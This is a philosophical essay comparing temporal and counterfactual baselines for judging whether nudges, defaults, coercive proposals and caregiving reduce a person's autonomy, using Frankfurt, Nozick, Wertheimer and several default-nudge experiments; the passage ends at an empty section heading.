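# Temporal and counterfactual baselines for judging whether an influence reduces autonomy

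## What it means for an influence to reduce autonomy

Personal autonomy means governing one's choices and life by one's own values and reasoning. It is a central value in Kant's moral philosophy and Mill's liberalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), autonomy is what makes paternalism (interfering with someone against her will for her own good) objectionable. Pugh notes in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* (2020) that it also underlies the medical doctrine of informed consent.

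Critics often charge that advertisers, governments and, lately, AI assistants reduce people's autonomy. Any such charge compares a person's current autonomy with a baseline, though critics seldom name both. The baseline may be the autonomy she had last year, the autonomy she would have had if nobody had interfered, or the autonomy she had a right to expect. The same influence can reduce her autonomy relative to one baseline and increase it relative to another.

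Comparing amounts of autonomy requires some idea of what autonomy is. It can't be freedom from all influence, since everything a person does responds to circumstances she did not choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the problem as distinguishing influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers agree that extreme cases, such as brainwashing and addiction, undermine it, but they disagree about why, so they have no shared rule to apply to milder cases.

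### Three accounts of self-government

On one family of views, whether an influence reduces autonomy depends on whether the person endorses what moves her. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack certain desires. A person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts with the same physiology who always give in to their cravings. One hates his craving and fights it, so he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, never considers which of his desires should win. Frankfurt was writing about persons and free will, but others adapted his account into a theory of autonomy.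 Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her, and that this identification must itself meet certain procedural constraints. The constraints are needed because the same indoctrination can produce both a person's desires and her approval of them, and checking that approval against still higher approvals starts a regress. On this view, an influence reduces autonomy when it gets someone to act on a desire she would rather not act on, or when it interferes with how she comes to approve of her desires.

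Strict versions of the endorsement view imply that an addict who doesn't object to his addiction governs himself. Those who find this implausible often turn to responsiveness to reasons, the view that a person governs herself only if her motives, or the processes behind them, would respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against what she does. Niker, Felsen and colleagues, in *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, describe Pat, a seventy-year-old who believes that children flourish only when their parents are married. He formed the belief honestly half a century ago, it fits with his other values, and he endorses it. He cannot bring himself to reconsider, even though his son's unmarried household is stable and his grandchildren are thriving. Niker and colleagues attribute this failure to his inability to revise an attitude in light of new evidence,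 which an endorsement test would not detect. A related view requires only that a person can assess her motives by what she herself believes and wants, and adjust them accordingly, even if many of her beliefs are false. On either view, an influence reduces a person's autonomy when it narrows the range of considerations that could have changed her mind.

Relational accounts start from the observation that people acquire the capacity for self-government from one another and can lose it the same way. Someone whom others have taught to think little of her own judgement may reason competently but lack the self-respect or self-trust that would make her viewpoint her own. Illness or a run of bad experience can do the same damage. Some writers, including Marina Oshana and Natalie Stoljar, also require what the literature calls substantive independence. On this view, a person must form her desires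 and plans free of constraint by others, and someone living under another's command is not autonomous even if she entered the arrangement freely. The standard objection is that this builds a view about good lives into the definition, so that people who knowingly choose obedience or a strict tradition fail the test because a theorist disapproves. Defenders reply that a purely procedural notion could not explain why people value autonomy at all. For relational theorists, an influence may reduce a person's autonomy without affecting any particular decision, by weakening her self-respect or self-trust or by putting her under someone else's control.

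One incompatibilist position is that any cause outside a person's control that settles her motives defeats her autonomy. This is a serious view about free will, but it does not help us compare how much harm two influences did, because if it is right, ordinary upbringing and mind control undermine autonomy alike.

### Degrees of autonomy, in one choice and over a life

Each of these accounts allows autonomy to come in degrees. Frankfurt remarked that adults may be "more or less wanton", depending on how often they act on desires about which they have formed no higher-order volition. A person can be open to many reasons or few, and self-trust varies between people and within one person from week to week.

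Many moral decisions, however, require a yes-or-no judgment about whether a person is autonomous. A doctor, for example, has to either accept a patient's refusal or override it. Philosophers therefore distinguish basic autonomy, a threshold that most adults pass, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches. Pugh points out that setting the threshold too high denies people authority over decisions that deserve respect, while setting it too low protects harmful decisions that should not be protected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral and political autonomy adds that we may owe a person the treatment due to an autonomous adult even when we know that outside pressure is limiting her, as long as she can still reflect and choose. An influence can therefore reduce someone's autonomy and still leave her well above the threshold, which is presumably what most disputed influences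 do if they reduce autonomy at all.

A person's autonomy can also differ depending on whether we consider a single choice (local autonomy) or her whole life or a long stretch of it (global autonomy). Addicted smokers are the usual example, since a smoker may run her career, friendships and politics according to her own values and still be helpless about cigarettes. Conversely, a woman who joins a strict religious order after years of thought makes a highly autonomous choice but, on the more demanding relational accounts, has much less autonomy afterwards. An influence can therefore increase one kind of autonomy and reduce the other, so the statement that it "reduced her autonomy" is incomplete unless it specifies which kind is meant.

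### Nudges and manipulation

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing any option or making any of them much harder or more expensive to choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for influences that are meant to help people choose better. In one common example, a canteen manager puts the salad at eye level and the chips lower down. The chips are still available at the same price, but more people take salad. In another, the pension default, an employer enrols new staff in a retirement savings plan unless they opt out, where previously they had to opt in. Staff can opt out by filling in one form, but many people keep the default, so more of them save.

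Some nudges only supply information or make it easier to follow. Others depend on quirks of judgement, as when a surgeon describes an operation by its 90% survival rate rather than its 10% fatality rate, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Philosophers disagree about whether nudges of the second sort are manipulative, partly because manipulation has no settled definition. It is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think objectionable, but there is no agreement on whether its defining feature is that it bypasses reason, tricks its target or puts pressure on her.

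Theories of autonomy assess a canteen diner's choice of salad differently. If she has been trying to eat better and wants that wish to win out over her fondness for chips, the display helps a desire she endorses. If she has no such wish, the nudge cannot be defended by appealing to her endorsement. A theorist who ties autonomy to reasons will ask whether she would still have chosen the chips if she had a good reason to, such as a long shift ahead and no supper. If she would have taken whatever was in front of her, her choice was hardly responsive to reasons, but it would have been no more responsive with the chips at eye level. A relational theorist may not worry about one shelf but may worry a good deal about a workplace that arranges everything on the assumption that its staff cannot look after themselves.

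The pension default is harder to judge because the choice is small but its consequences last for decades. A new employee who never looks at the form exercises very little autonomy in enrolling. Thirty years later, she has savings that let her live more as she likes. Whether this increases her global autonomy depends on whether having options is part of autonomy or part of freedom, as a separate concept. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, treats options as part of autonomy. She divides autonomy into authenticity, meaning that a person's values and reasons are really their own, and agency, meaning that the person can act on them and has meaningful options for doing so. On a narrower conception, which limits autonomy to the independence and authenticity of a person's desires, the savings make the employee freer but don't change her autonomy.

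### Levels and differences

"This choice is not very autonomous" describes a level of autonomy, while "this influence reduced her autonomy" describes a difference between two levels. The claims are easy to confuse because they sound like the same complaint.

To judge a person's level of autonomy in making a choice, one examines the person and the choice using an account of autonomy. One might ask whether she endorses the desire, whether a reason could have moved her, or whether she trusts her own judgement. Deciding whether to respect the choice also requires a threshold. None of this requires knowing what she was like a year ago or what she would be like had the influence never occurred. Historical accounts of autonomy do consider her past, since they make her autonomy today depend partly on how she came by her values, but they use that history to help determine her present level and do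 not compare it with another.

Someone who looks only at a person's level of autonomy, and not at the difference an influence made, can blame an influence that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Pat's conviction about marriage is not very responsive to evidence, but no one did anything to him. Suppose, in another case, that a salesman flusters an unusually careful investor into deciding an hour sooner than she would have liked. He has reduced her autonomy, even though she may still have chosen more autonomously than most people ever do with money.

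A difference, then, needs two levels, and that is why it needs a baseline. The temporal baseline is the person's own state at an earlier time. The counterfactual baseline is the state she would have been in, at the same time, had the influence been absent or different. Write *A* for the degree of a person's autonomy in some kind of choice. Then:

- temporal difference = *A*(after) − *A*(before)
- counterfactual difference = *A*(with the influence) − *A*(without it), at the same time

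If we measure them at the same later moment, *A*(after) and *A*(with the influence) both equal how autonomous she actually is after the influence. The temporal and counterfactual comparisons then differ only in what they subtract. One could also subtract the level of autonomy she was entitled to, regardless of what she had before or would have had without the influence. This gives a moralized baseline, like the one some theorists of coercion use to distinguish threats from offers.

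Two invented cases show how far apart the temporal and counterfactual differences can lie. The scores run from 0 to 1.

A woman chooses her food fairly thoughtfully, scoring 0.7. A heavy advertising campaign for snacks then begins, which alone would have lowered her score to 0.4. Her canteen puts up a display as a nudge to counteract the advertising, and her score ends up at 0.6. That is 0.1 lower than before the campaign but 0.2 higher than it would have been with the advertising alone.

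(b) A recent widow makes few decisions for herself, and her autonomy is at 0.4. It would have recovered to 0.8 as her grief eased, but her brother-in-law kindly and constantly steers her through every decision, and it ends at 0.6. That is 0.2 higher than where it started and 0.2 lower than where it would have been without him.

| Case | Before | Without the influence | With the influence | Temporal difference | Counterfactual difference |
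|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Counter-display | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| (b) Brother-in-law | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Both women end at 0.6, so their final levels don't distinguish the canteen's influence from the brother-in-law's. The temporal difference implies that the canteen did harm and the brother-in-law did good, while the counterfactual difference implies the opposite.

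The temporal difference minus the counterfactual difference is *A*(without) − *A*(before), because *A*(with the influence) cancels. This is the change the person would have gone through anyway. It is −0.3 in case (a), because of the advertising, and +0.4 in case (b), because of the recovery. If her autonomy would have stayed the same without the influence, the two differences are equal and the choice of baseline does not matter. They have opposite signs exactly when her actual autonomy falls between its earlier level and the level it would otherwise have reached. The choice of baseline therefore matters most for people whose autonomy is already changing, such as the young, the ill, the grieving and anyone under sustained pressure from elsewhere.

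The scores are only illustrative, since there is no agreed scale of autonomy and nobody could defend 0.6 over 0.55. But the direction of a change depends only on how the states are ranked, so any scale that ranks the widow's three states in the same order will show a rise on the temporal comparison and a fall on the counterfactual one. Saying that the canteen's gain was twice its loss would require a scale with equal intervals, which no account of autonomy provides. Even the ranking can be unclear if autonomy is a set of separable dimensions, as some theorists, including Catriona Mackenzie and Suzy Killmister, hold. If the brother-in-law had taught the widow to weigh evidence about her finances while sapping her confidence that she could manage them, he would have raised her autonomy on one dimension and lowered it on another. Whether it rose or fell overall would depend on how much each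 dimension counts.

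## Comparing a person with how she was before

People who feel they have lost some control over their lives usually describe the loss by looking back. A gambler remembers that he used to leave the casino when he had planned to. A retired teacher who now copies her son's list at elections remembers reading up on every candidate. Both treat an earlier self as the standard. The temporal baseline formalizes this comparison by measuring how much a person's autonomy has changed. Each of three decisions can reverse the verdict: what to measure, which earlier moment counts as "before", and how long to wait before measuring again.

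### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a staff canteen starts giving everyone a healthy lunch unless they pick another dish on a screen. Marta, who works there, has wanted to eat better for years but has mostly failed.

One could measure how autonomously Marta chooses a single lunch, how capable she is of choosing food by herself, or what she values in food. After a year of defaults, these may have changed in different ways. Her usual lunch now fits her wish to eat well, so a theorist who cares about endorsement will probably count it as more autonomous than the lunches she used to regret. On holiday, she has more trouble choosing from an unfamiliar menu than she once did, because she is out of practice. She has also begun to care about where her food comes from. This change in her values does not by itself make her better or worse at governing herself by them.

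*Nudging and Autonomy* (Engelen and Nys, 2019) draws a related distinction between "autonomy", the ability to set one's own ends, and "autocracy", a term from Kant for the ability to achieve them. If a vegetarian who is prone to temptation takes the lentils because the canteen displays them prominently, she gains autocracy, but her autonomy in this narrow sense is unchanged. On the wider usage, which counts living by one's values as part of governing oneself, her autonomy increases. *Defaults change choices, not minds* (Tanner, Cokely and Feltz, 2025), which reports experiments on the acceptance of recycled water, makes a similar distinction in its title between changing what a person chooses and changing what she thinks.

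The day before the default began is too late a baseline if the canteen announced the scheme a month ahead and Marta stopped bothering to choose then. It is also a poor baseline if she had just come through an exhausting few months and was eating whatever was nearest. This second problem is common because people tend to look for help when things are going badly. An unusually bad state often improves by itself, which statisticians call regression to the mean, so a baseline taken at a low point can make a later influence look more helpful than it was.

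The length of the window also matters. Suppose Marta's capacity to choose food by herself scores 0.6 a year before the default, 0.5 the day before, 0.4 after a month of it and 0.55 after a year. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| Starting point | After one month (0.4) | After one year (0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| A year before the default (0.6) | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| The day before the default (0.5) | −0.1 | +0.05 |

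Three of the four comparisons show a loss, but the one most people would make, between the day before the scheme began and its first anniversary, shows a gain.

Real behaviour can also change direction like this. In Roth, Waldman and Erev's (2024) *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, 180 people chose 100 times between two keys, one labelled as the recommended default. For 84 of them, the recommended key paid a little less than the other in 90% of rounds but avoided a large loss in the remaining 10%, which made it slightly better on average. Acceptance of the recommendation started at about 73%. In this group it fell to roughly 25% within 20 rounds and then climbed back to about 40%. Comparing round 1 with round 20 suggests that experience weakened the recommendation's influence, while a comparison that starts at round 20 suggests that its influence was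 growing. When Roth and colleagues ran the experiment with 165 participants and a preselected default, the later rise was too small to be statistically significant. Following a recommendation is not the same as lacking autonomy, but a measure of autonomy could easily follow the same sort of curve.

### Why the earlier state is an attractive reference point

Both states in a temporal comparison happened. Someone can interview Marta before the default begins and test her again a year later, without working out what she would have been like if the canteen had never installed the screen. This is a serious advantage, because people can easily tailor claims about what would have happened to suit their interests. A tobacco company, for example, can always suggest that a smoker would have taken up another harmful habit.

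Evidence about the past is often poor in practice. Few people take measurements before an influence starts, and someone who has lost confidence in her own judgement may misremember how good it used to be. An earlier measurement would have filled that gap, but no measurement could show how Marta's year would have gone without the influence.

The temporal baseline also fits the complaint that people make. The gambler remembers going home with money in his pocket, and he does not need a theory about how he would have lived in a town without a casino. A friend might reply that the gambler would have become hooked on something else anyway. The friend may be right about how much to blame the casino, but his reply gives the gambler no reason to doubt that he has lost something.

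Perhaps the best argument for comparing a person with her earlier self is that it can detect slow erosion. Engelen and Nys report the worry of Frank Furedi, a critic of nudging, that giving nudgers free rein would erode people's responsibility and moral independence. No single default could do that. A woman may meet a thousand defaults in a decade, and she would be much the same if any one of them were removed, so checking each against its own absence finds nothing. Yet over those ten years she may have gone from reading forms to never reading them, and comparing her with her younger self captures the whole change. In principle, one could get the same total by imagining her decade without any defaults, but that world is so unlike the actual one that few people would trust a guess about it. The comparison with her younger self doesn't show what caused the change, however, because the same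 ten years may also have brought her two children, a harder job and worse eyesight.

### One choice and the capacity to choose

Furedi worries about a capacity, whereas much of the philosophical debate about nudges is about single choices. Engelen and Nys separate the two. The short-run worry is that a nudge undermines a person's autonomy in the choice at hand by shaping her preference or steering her without her knowledge. The long-run worry is that living among nudges gradually weakens her ability to decide for herself. They set the long-run worry aside and argue against the short-run one.

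Their wording shifts from a counterfactual baseline to a temporal one. They write that assessing a nudge typically takes "a counterfactual, non-nudged situation" for comparison, but then conclude that nudges typically leave people "as autonomous as they were before". The shift is harmless when a diner takes two minutes to choose lunch, since nothing else about her changes in that time. Over twenty years of defaults it would be a mistake, because she would have changed a good deal without the defaults. Their defence of the single nudge can therefore succeed without answering the worry about long-run effects. They grant in a note that one could argue that repeated, intentional steering in one direction gradually erodes a person's ability to set her own ends.

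The long-run effect on autonomy could be positive or negative. If deciding well takes practice, people who seldom have to decide will get worse at it. Sunstein argues for the opposite effect, because attention is limited and good defaults on small matters leave more of it for the decisions people care about. Marta might then think less about her lunch and more about her next job. Engelen and Nys point out that this argument applies best to trivial choices, while many disputed nudges concern pensions, insurance and organ donation.

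*'Good Nudge Lullaby'* (de Haan and Linde, 2016) provides some laboratory evidence for the pessimistic view. Participants repeatedly chose among six options that were hard to compare. One group always had the best option as its default, while a control group had a random one. After 25 rounds, both groups had random defaults. The group that was used to good defaults was more likely to follow the random ones, and did worse as a result. NHH's *Default options can lead to poorer choices* (2017), a news article from the Norwegian business school where de Haan was a researcher, adds that participants quickly noticed the change and many stopped taking the default, but the group still chose worse than the control group.

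*Nudge lullaby* (2011), a working version of the paper, reports that the gap remained after adjusting for a proxy for effort, which counts against the idea that good defaults had simply made people lazy. It also reports a significant effect among men but no significant effect among women, so the result may not hold for everyone.

The participants' loss is open to interpretation. Someone who has seen 25 good defaults has a decent reason to trust the next one, so some of the later mistakes may have been sensible. That explanation is less convincing once people notice the change and keep choosing badly. According to NHH, De Haan attributes the mistakes to an error in thinking that makes choices more attractive to people who have made them before. If he is right, the participants' past choices had made them less responsive to the reasons in front of them, which on a reasons-based theory is a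 loss of autonomy in the later choices.

This conclusion rests on a comparison with a control group at the same time, so the baseline is counterfactual. A before-and-after comparison of the nudged group would have been almost worthless, because their results were likely to fall once the good defaults stopped, even if they had lost no skill. The long-run worry is usually described as a decline over time, but the evidence for it here is a difference between groups with different pasts.

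Participants in the experiment also never chose unaided, since a random default stayed in place to the end, and a few dozen rounds reveal little about decades of pension forms. Other studies followed people for longer but measured different things. Sam Maglio, a marketing professor, ran two experiments on whether people keep using what a nudge led them to choose, and he concludes in University of Toronto's *'Nudging' consumers is a common marketing tactic* that nudges backfire over long periods. This doesn't show that people became worse at choosing, since someone can drop a subscription while choosing as well as ever. In a randomized experiment on studying, described in *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, students who had used the AI assistant ChatGPT got 57.5% right on a surprise test 45 days later, against 68.5% for those who had studied by traditional methods. This comes closer to testing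 a lasting capacity, but the capacity was memory. None of these experiments tested the long-run worry directly, which would require measuring people's unaided choices, nudging some of them for months, withdrawing the nudges and measuring everyone again.

### Where looking back misleads

A fifteen-year-old girl becomes more autonomous each year in almost any household. Even if a domineering stepfather makes all her decisions about money, she will probably handle money better at eighteen than at fifteen. The temporal difference is positive, as it was for the widow whose brother-in-law steered her while she recovered from grief. Comparing a person only with her earlier self therefore doesn't show whether an influence helped her or she grew in spite of it.

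Learning causes further trouble when the quantity being compared is a set of values. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, stresses that people exercise autonomy over time as they develop identities, free themselves from others and change their minds. If distance from one's earlier values counted as a loss of autonomy, a good education could count as a large loss. Engelen and Nys discuss a meat lover who picks the vegetarian dish because of a nudge, explains this to himself by deciding that he must like vegetarian food, and comes to prefer it. They think this need not violate his autonomy, since people's preferences change all the time through processes they don't fully control. A critic may still object to the process that produced this change, but that objection doesn't depend on how large the change was.

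How much authority a person's earlier self should have is a separate question. Some philosophers find it puzzling that anyone can act autonomously on an old decision. If a man decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch and buys it at noon, he seems to be obeying his earlier self. David Velleman answers that a decision must give the later self a reason to carry it out. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, object that the man would then be eating the burrito partly to preserve his autonomy, although he chose it because it would be delicious. They add that giving someone a new reason to do as you wish can be coercive, as when a robber threatens him. They see no puzzle, because the man at breakfast and the man at noon are the same agent acting on his own intention.

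If they are right about that, there seems to be little reason to rank his earlier wishes above his later ones just because they came first. He is the same agent when he reconsiders at noon and orders soup. The temporal baseline can allow for this if we use it to compare how well he governed himself at each time and don't count a new desire as a loss of autonomy.

Decline creates the opposite problem from growth. Consider a man with dementia whose daughter labels his cupboards, sets out two shirts each morning instead of twenty, and reads his letters aloud so that he can answer them himself. Two years later he decides fewer things for himself than when she started. The temporal difference is negative, as it was for the canteen display that offset only part of the snack advertising, although her help may be the reason he decides anything at all. The natural correction is to allow for the decline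 he would have suffered anyway, perhaps by looking at other patients at the same stage. This is sensible, but it requires estimating how he would have fared without her, and the main advantage of the temporal baseline was that it required no such estimate.

People may also be under other influences before a nudge reaches them. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, a review of the literature on defaults, concludes that the initial arrangement of options regularly impedes consumers' autonomy before any nudge is introduced. Suppose a supermarket has kept sweets by the till for years and now replaces them with nuts. A shopper who used to grab sweets without thinking now grabs nuts without thinking. Her autonomy has hardly changed, and the manager can truthfully say so in defence of the nuts. The strength of that defence depends on whether the sweets were acceptable,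 which a comparison with last month doesn't test. Comparing her instead with how she was when there was nothing by the till would wrongly blame the nuts for a loss of autonomy that the sweets caused.

Even an ordinary past choice can influence what a person chooses later. *Default pull* notes that people tend to stay with their retirement provider when new options appear, although most people choosing for the first time prefer the new ones. Inertia may therefore explain much of an existing customer's state before a nudge.

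First-time choosers aren't subject to that pull, but they have no "before" either. A new employee who has never chosen a pension has no earlier level of autonomy in choosing pensions to compare with her present one. Engelen and Nys find a similar problem with undecided diners. A diner with no settled preference offers "no baseline condition or reference point" for judging whether she achieves her ends. They therefore look beyond her particular preferences to what she cares about more generally. Someone who cares about animals but hasn't decided on a lunch could eat a range of dishes without going against her values. Engelen and Nys call the limits of this range her "perimeters of autonomy", and nudging her from lentils to mushrooms keeps her inside them.

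This is a reasonable way to judge whether a choice fits a person's values, but it gives only one level of autonomy, with no earlier level to compare it with. One can sometimes get an earlier level by measuring something broader, such as financial decisions in general instead of pension choices, though this may miss whatever is specific to pensions. A broader measure doesn't help with a very young child, because her upbringing creates the capacity that someone would need to have measured beforehand.

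Some losses vanish because the baseline keeps moving. Imagine a husband who takes over decisions from his wife one at a time: the car insurance in January, the summer holiday in March, the savings account in May. Each time she compares her position with how things stood last month, and the difference seems too small to argue about. Write *A*₀ for her autonomy at the start and *A*ₙ for her autonomy after *n* steps. Then

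*A*ₙ − *A*₀ = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) + (*A*₂ − *A*₁) + … + (*A*ₙ − *A*ₙ₋₁).

If she objects only to drops of more than 0.05 and each step lowers her score by 0.03, she will never object, although twenty steps lower it by 0.6. This arithmetic assumes that the scores have equal intervals, but the same problem arises without that assumption if she renews the comparison after every step and each step is too small for her to notice or mind.

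If the wife compares herself each year with the woman she was when she married, she can notice a gradual loss of autonomy that comparisons over short periods miss. Over twenty years, though, ageing, learning and many other influences also add to the loss or hide part of it, and her husband can blame any of them. This makes it hard to tell who caused the loss. She could make both short and long comparisons, which would at least alert her that she had lost some autonomy, but she would need other evidence to trace the loss to him.

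### When the past is part of the score

Historical theories of autonomy are easy to confuse with the temporal baseline because they also consider a person's past, specifically how she came by her values. On John Christman's version, as Baumann describes it, a motive counts as her own if she would not feel deeply alienated from it when reflecting on the process that produced it.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele uses two imaginary philosophers to argue that history matters to autonomy. Ann works extremely hard because, after long reflection, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests and works shorter hours. Their dean wants more output, so he hires brainwashers who study Ann, secretly implant her values in Beth and remove the values that competed with them. Beth wakes up, examines her new values and wholeheartedly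 approves of them. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth is not. Since the two are now psychologically alike in these respects, only their histories could explain the difference.

The temporal baseline compares Beth with how she was last week. Whether she is less autonomous now depends on the theory of autonomy used to score her. On a historical theory, her score drops overnight, because last week's values were her own and today's are not. On a theory like Frankfurt's, which looks only at how a person's present desires fit together, Beth now scores as high as Ann. That may be higher than she scored last week, when she had mixed feelings about her work. If so, subtracting last week's score from today's implies that brainwashing made her more autonomous. The temporal baseline therefore counts against the dean only if the scores already take history into account.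 The starting date matters here too. If the comparison starts the morning after the brainwashing, Beth's autonomy does not change on either theory.

Judging a person's autonomy by the history of her values can also give a different result from comparing her with how she was before, even when no one has been brainwashed. A woman whose parents indoctrinated her from infancy, and whose outlook has never changed, shows no loss of autonomy between thirty and forty, yet a historical theory may imply that her values were never her own. A man who develops dementia at sixty-five has lost a lot of autonomy by seventy, although he acquired his values legitimately and still holds most of them.

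## Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

The daughter who labels her father's cupboards can say that without her he would decide even less for himself. She is comparing him with how he would be today without her help. On this counterfactual baseline, she isn't to blame for the autonomy he has lost to dementia, and she deserves credit for what he has kept.

But "without her" can mean several things. Her brother might have moved in and decided everything, a carer might have come twice a week, or their father might have gone into a home. Their father would probably have kept a different amount of autonomy in each case, so her help may have increased his autonomy compared with living under her brother's control but reduced it compared with having a very good carer. The counterfactual difference is undefined until someone specifies what would have replaced her help. Philosophers first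 worked out how much the choice of alternative matters when they tried to distinguish threats from offers.

### Three baselines from the theory of coercion

A robber who says "Your money or your life" makes a threat, and an employer who says "Work for me and I will pay you" makes an offer. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual distinction: a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she does not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she does. Both definitions need a baseline for judging whether she is worse or better off. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, shows why with the example of a bookseller who asks an exorbitant price for a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty*. In a sense, the bookseller makes a demand and threatens to withhold the book. But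 on most theories he differs from the robber because a buyer who walks away is no worse off than she was before they met.

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" judges threats and offers against the normal and expected course of events. People normally keep both their money and their lives, so a robber who forces his victim to choose between them is making a threat. But what is normal varies from place to place. *Coercion* (2026), a set of teaching notes on Nozick's essay, discusses a man who demands something in return for saving a swimmer from drowning. His demand is a threat where people routinely rescue one another, but an offer where they routinely let one another drown.

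Nozick describes a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. The owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some unpleasant task. This is an offer compared with the normal course of events, yet it seems coercive. Nozick therefore introduced another baseline, the morally required course of events, in which the owner beats nobody and owns no slave. The proposal is a threat compared with that baseline.

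Nozick did not always give the moral baseline priority. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, recounts Nozick's case of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day also demands that the addict do an unpleasant task. If morality requires the supplier to sell no drugs, the proposal leaves the addict no worse off than the moral baseline. Nozick still called it a threat, because the addict would normally have got the dose for $20 alone. His rule was that when the two baselines differ, the one the recipient prefers applies. This is the moral baseline for the slave, who prefers not to be beaten, and the normal one for the addict, who prefers the usual price.

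Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as a standard. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they would normally have been, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Zimmerman agrees, at least where the customer can get a better price elsewhere. Frankfurt's alternative is to compare the recipient's situation with what it would have been had the proposer never intervened. *Coercion* (2026), the notes on Frankfurt from the same course, calls this the "subtraction baseline".

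The result of subtraction depends on how much we remove. If we remove only the slave owner's proposal, the slave gets his usual beating, so the proposal is an offer. If we remove the owner altogether, nobody is there to beat the slave, so the proposal is a threat. Similarly, removing the drug supplier's new demand leaves the addict able to buy a dose for $20, while removing the supplier leaves him with no dose. Subtraction is therefore no more definite than "the normal course of events" until we specify which conduct to remove.

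Frankfurt supplemented subtraction with other conditions, holding that refusing someone a benefit can be a threat if she depends on the proposer for it, needs it badly and faces an unfair price. Zimmerman quotes his remark that a butcher's price rise is no threat if the butcher isn't "taking improper advantage" of having the customer in his power. Zimmerman concludes that Frankfurt's account is a moral one after all, because applying it requires judging what is improper.

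Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) explicitly included morality in the baseline. Suppose that A finds B drowning and proposes to save him for $10,000. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a set of course notes on Wertheimer, describes a statistical test, which projects B's present situation forward without A. B would drown, so A's proposal is an offer. A moral test compares the proposal with what A ought to do. If A has a duty to rescue B for free, the proposal is a threat. Wertheimer also described a phenomenological test, which depends on how the proposal seems to the person who receives it.

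Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, adapts a pair of cases from Wertheimer that make the moral test attractive. B urgently needs some medicine. In the first case, a private pharmacist sells it to him for $50, a reasonable price that he can easily afford. In the second, a publicly funded pharmacist who is required to dispense it for free demands a $50 kickback. Neither pharmacist will accept less, and B has little choice but to pay. Yet only the corrupt pharmacist seems to wrong him, and he could fairly demand his money back only from her. The relevant difference is that in the second case B already had a right to the medicine for free, and a moralized baseline includes such rights.

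According to *Notes to Coercion*, part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer allowed several baselines and chose among them by what was at issue, although on his analysis questions about wrongness and responsibility seem to require the moralized one. *Notes to Coercion* also points out that throwing a woman overboard violates her rights, but that it is less clear whether refusing her an easy rescue does. If it doesn't, someone could demand a fortune to pull her from the water without threatening or coercing her. People who disagree about rights will therefore disagree about where the moralized baseline lies.

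### From options to deliberation

All three baselines apply to a canteen that puts salad at eye level. The expected course of events is the layout diners are used to. The subtraction baseline is how the counter would have looked if the manager had not arranged it to sell salad. The moralized baseline is what the manager owed the diners, perhaps accurate labels and enough time to read them.

If we compare only a diner's options, however, the choice of baseline makes almost no difference. She can have salad or chips at the same price in every case, because a nudge by definition barely changes the options. Any effect on her autonomy comes through how she decides, so we have to compare how she deliberates.

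A few nudges fall in between. Kiener reports an example from Caloia, in which researchers in El Paso put mirrors inside the front wall of shopping carts to make shoppers more conscious of themselves and their weight. Caloia argues that the mirrors can shame obese people and that this psychological burden can make the mirrors coercive. A shopper who would be ashamed to see herself putting a cake in the cart has a worse option than before, so a coercion theorist can treat the mirror much like a small penalty, which people don't face when they reach past a salad to get other food.

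A person's preferences are also a less useful measure when we judge influences on deliberation rather than on options. A robbery does not change the victim's preferences. She wants to keep both her money and her life throughout, which is how we know the robber has made her situation worse. Nozick could even let the recipient's preferences determine the baseline. But a nudge may change the preferences themselves, as it did for the meat lover who took the vegetarian dish and came to like it. Before the nudge, he would have preferred the old counter, and afterwards he might prefer the new one, so Nozick's rule would give different baselines depending on when we asked him.

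Coercion also involves a choice that the victim knows about and resents. On Nozick's account, she must know that someone has threatened her. Zimmerman traces her unfreedom to a frustrated desire. Once she is facing the gun, she wants to hand over her money, but she wanted not to face that choice at all. A diner who never notices the display has no such desire for it to frustrate. Zimmerman mentions another view, on which a person is unfree only if she would fail to do something even if she wanted to. The diner isn't unfree in this sense either, since she would get the chips if she wanted them. If the display reduces her autonomy, it must do so in a way that these accounts don't cover.

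An influence can even improve someone's options while reducing their autonomy. Frankfurt describes a man who would rather be famous than obscure but doesn't want that preference to move him. Someone offers to make him famous, and he finds that he can't refuse. The offer gave him a new option without a threat, but he acts on a desire that he wishes had no power over him, and Frankfurt held that the offer coerced him. Anyone who checked only whether the man's options had improved would miss this.

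People's entitlements are also harder to specify. Public rules establish B's right to free medicine. A diner surely has a right not to be lied to about the salad, but it is much less clear that she has a right to a counter that doesn't draw her eye, or to fifteen quiet minutes to think about lunch. The moralized baseline is therefore easier to apply to a kickback than to the way food is displayed.

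### The canteen in figures

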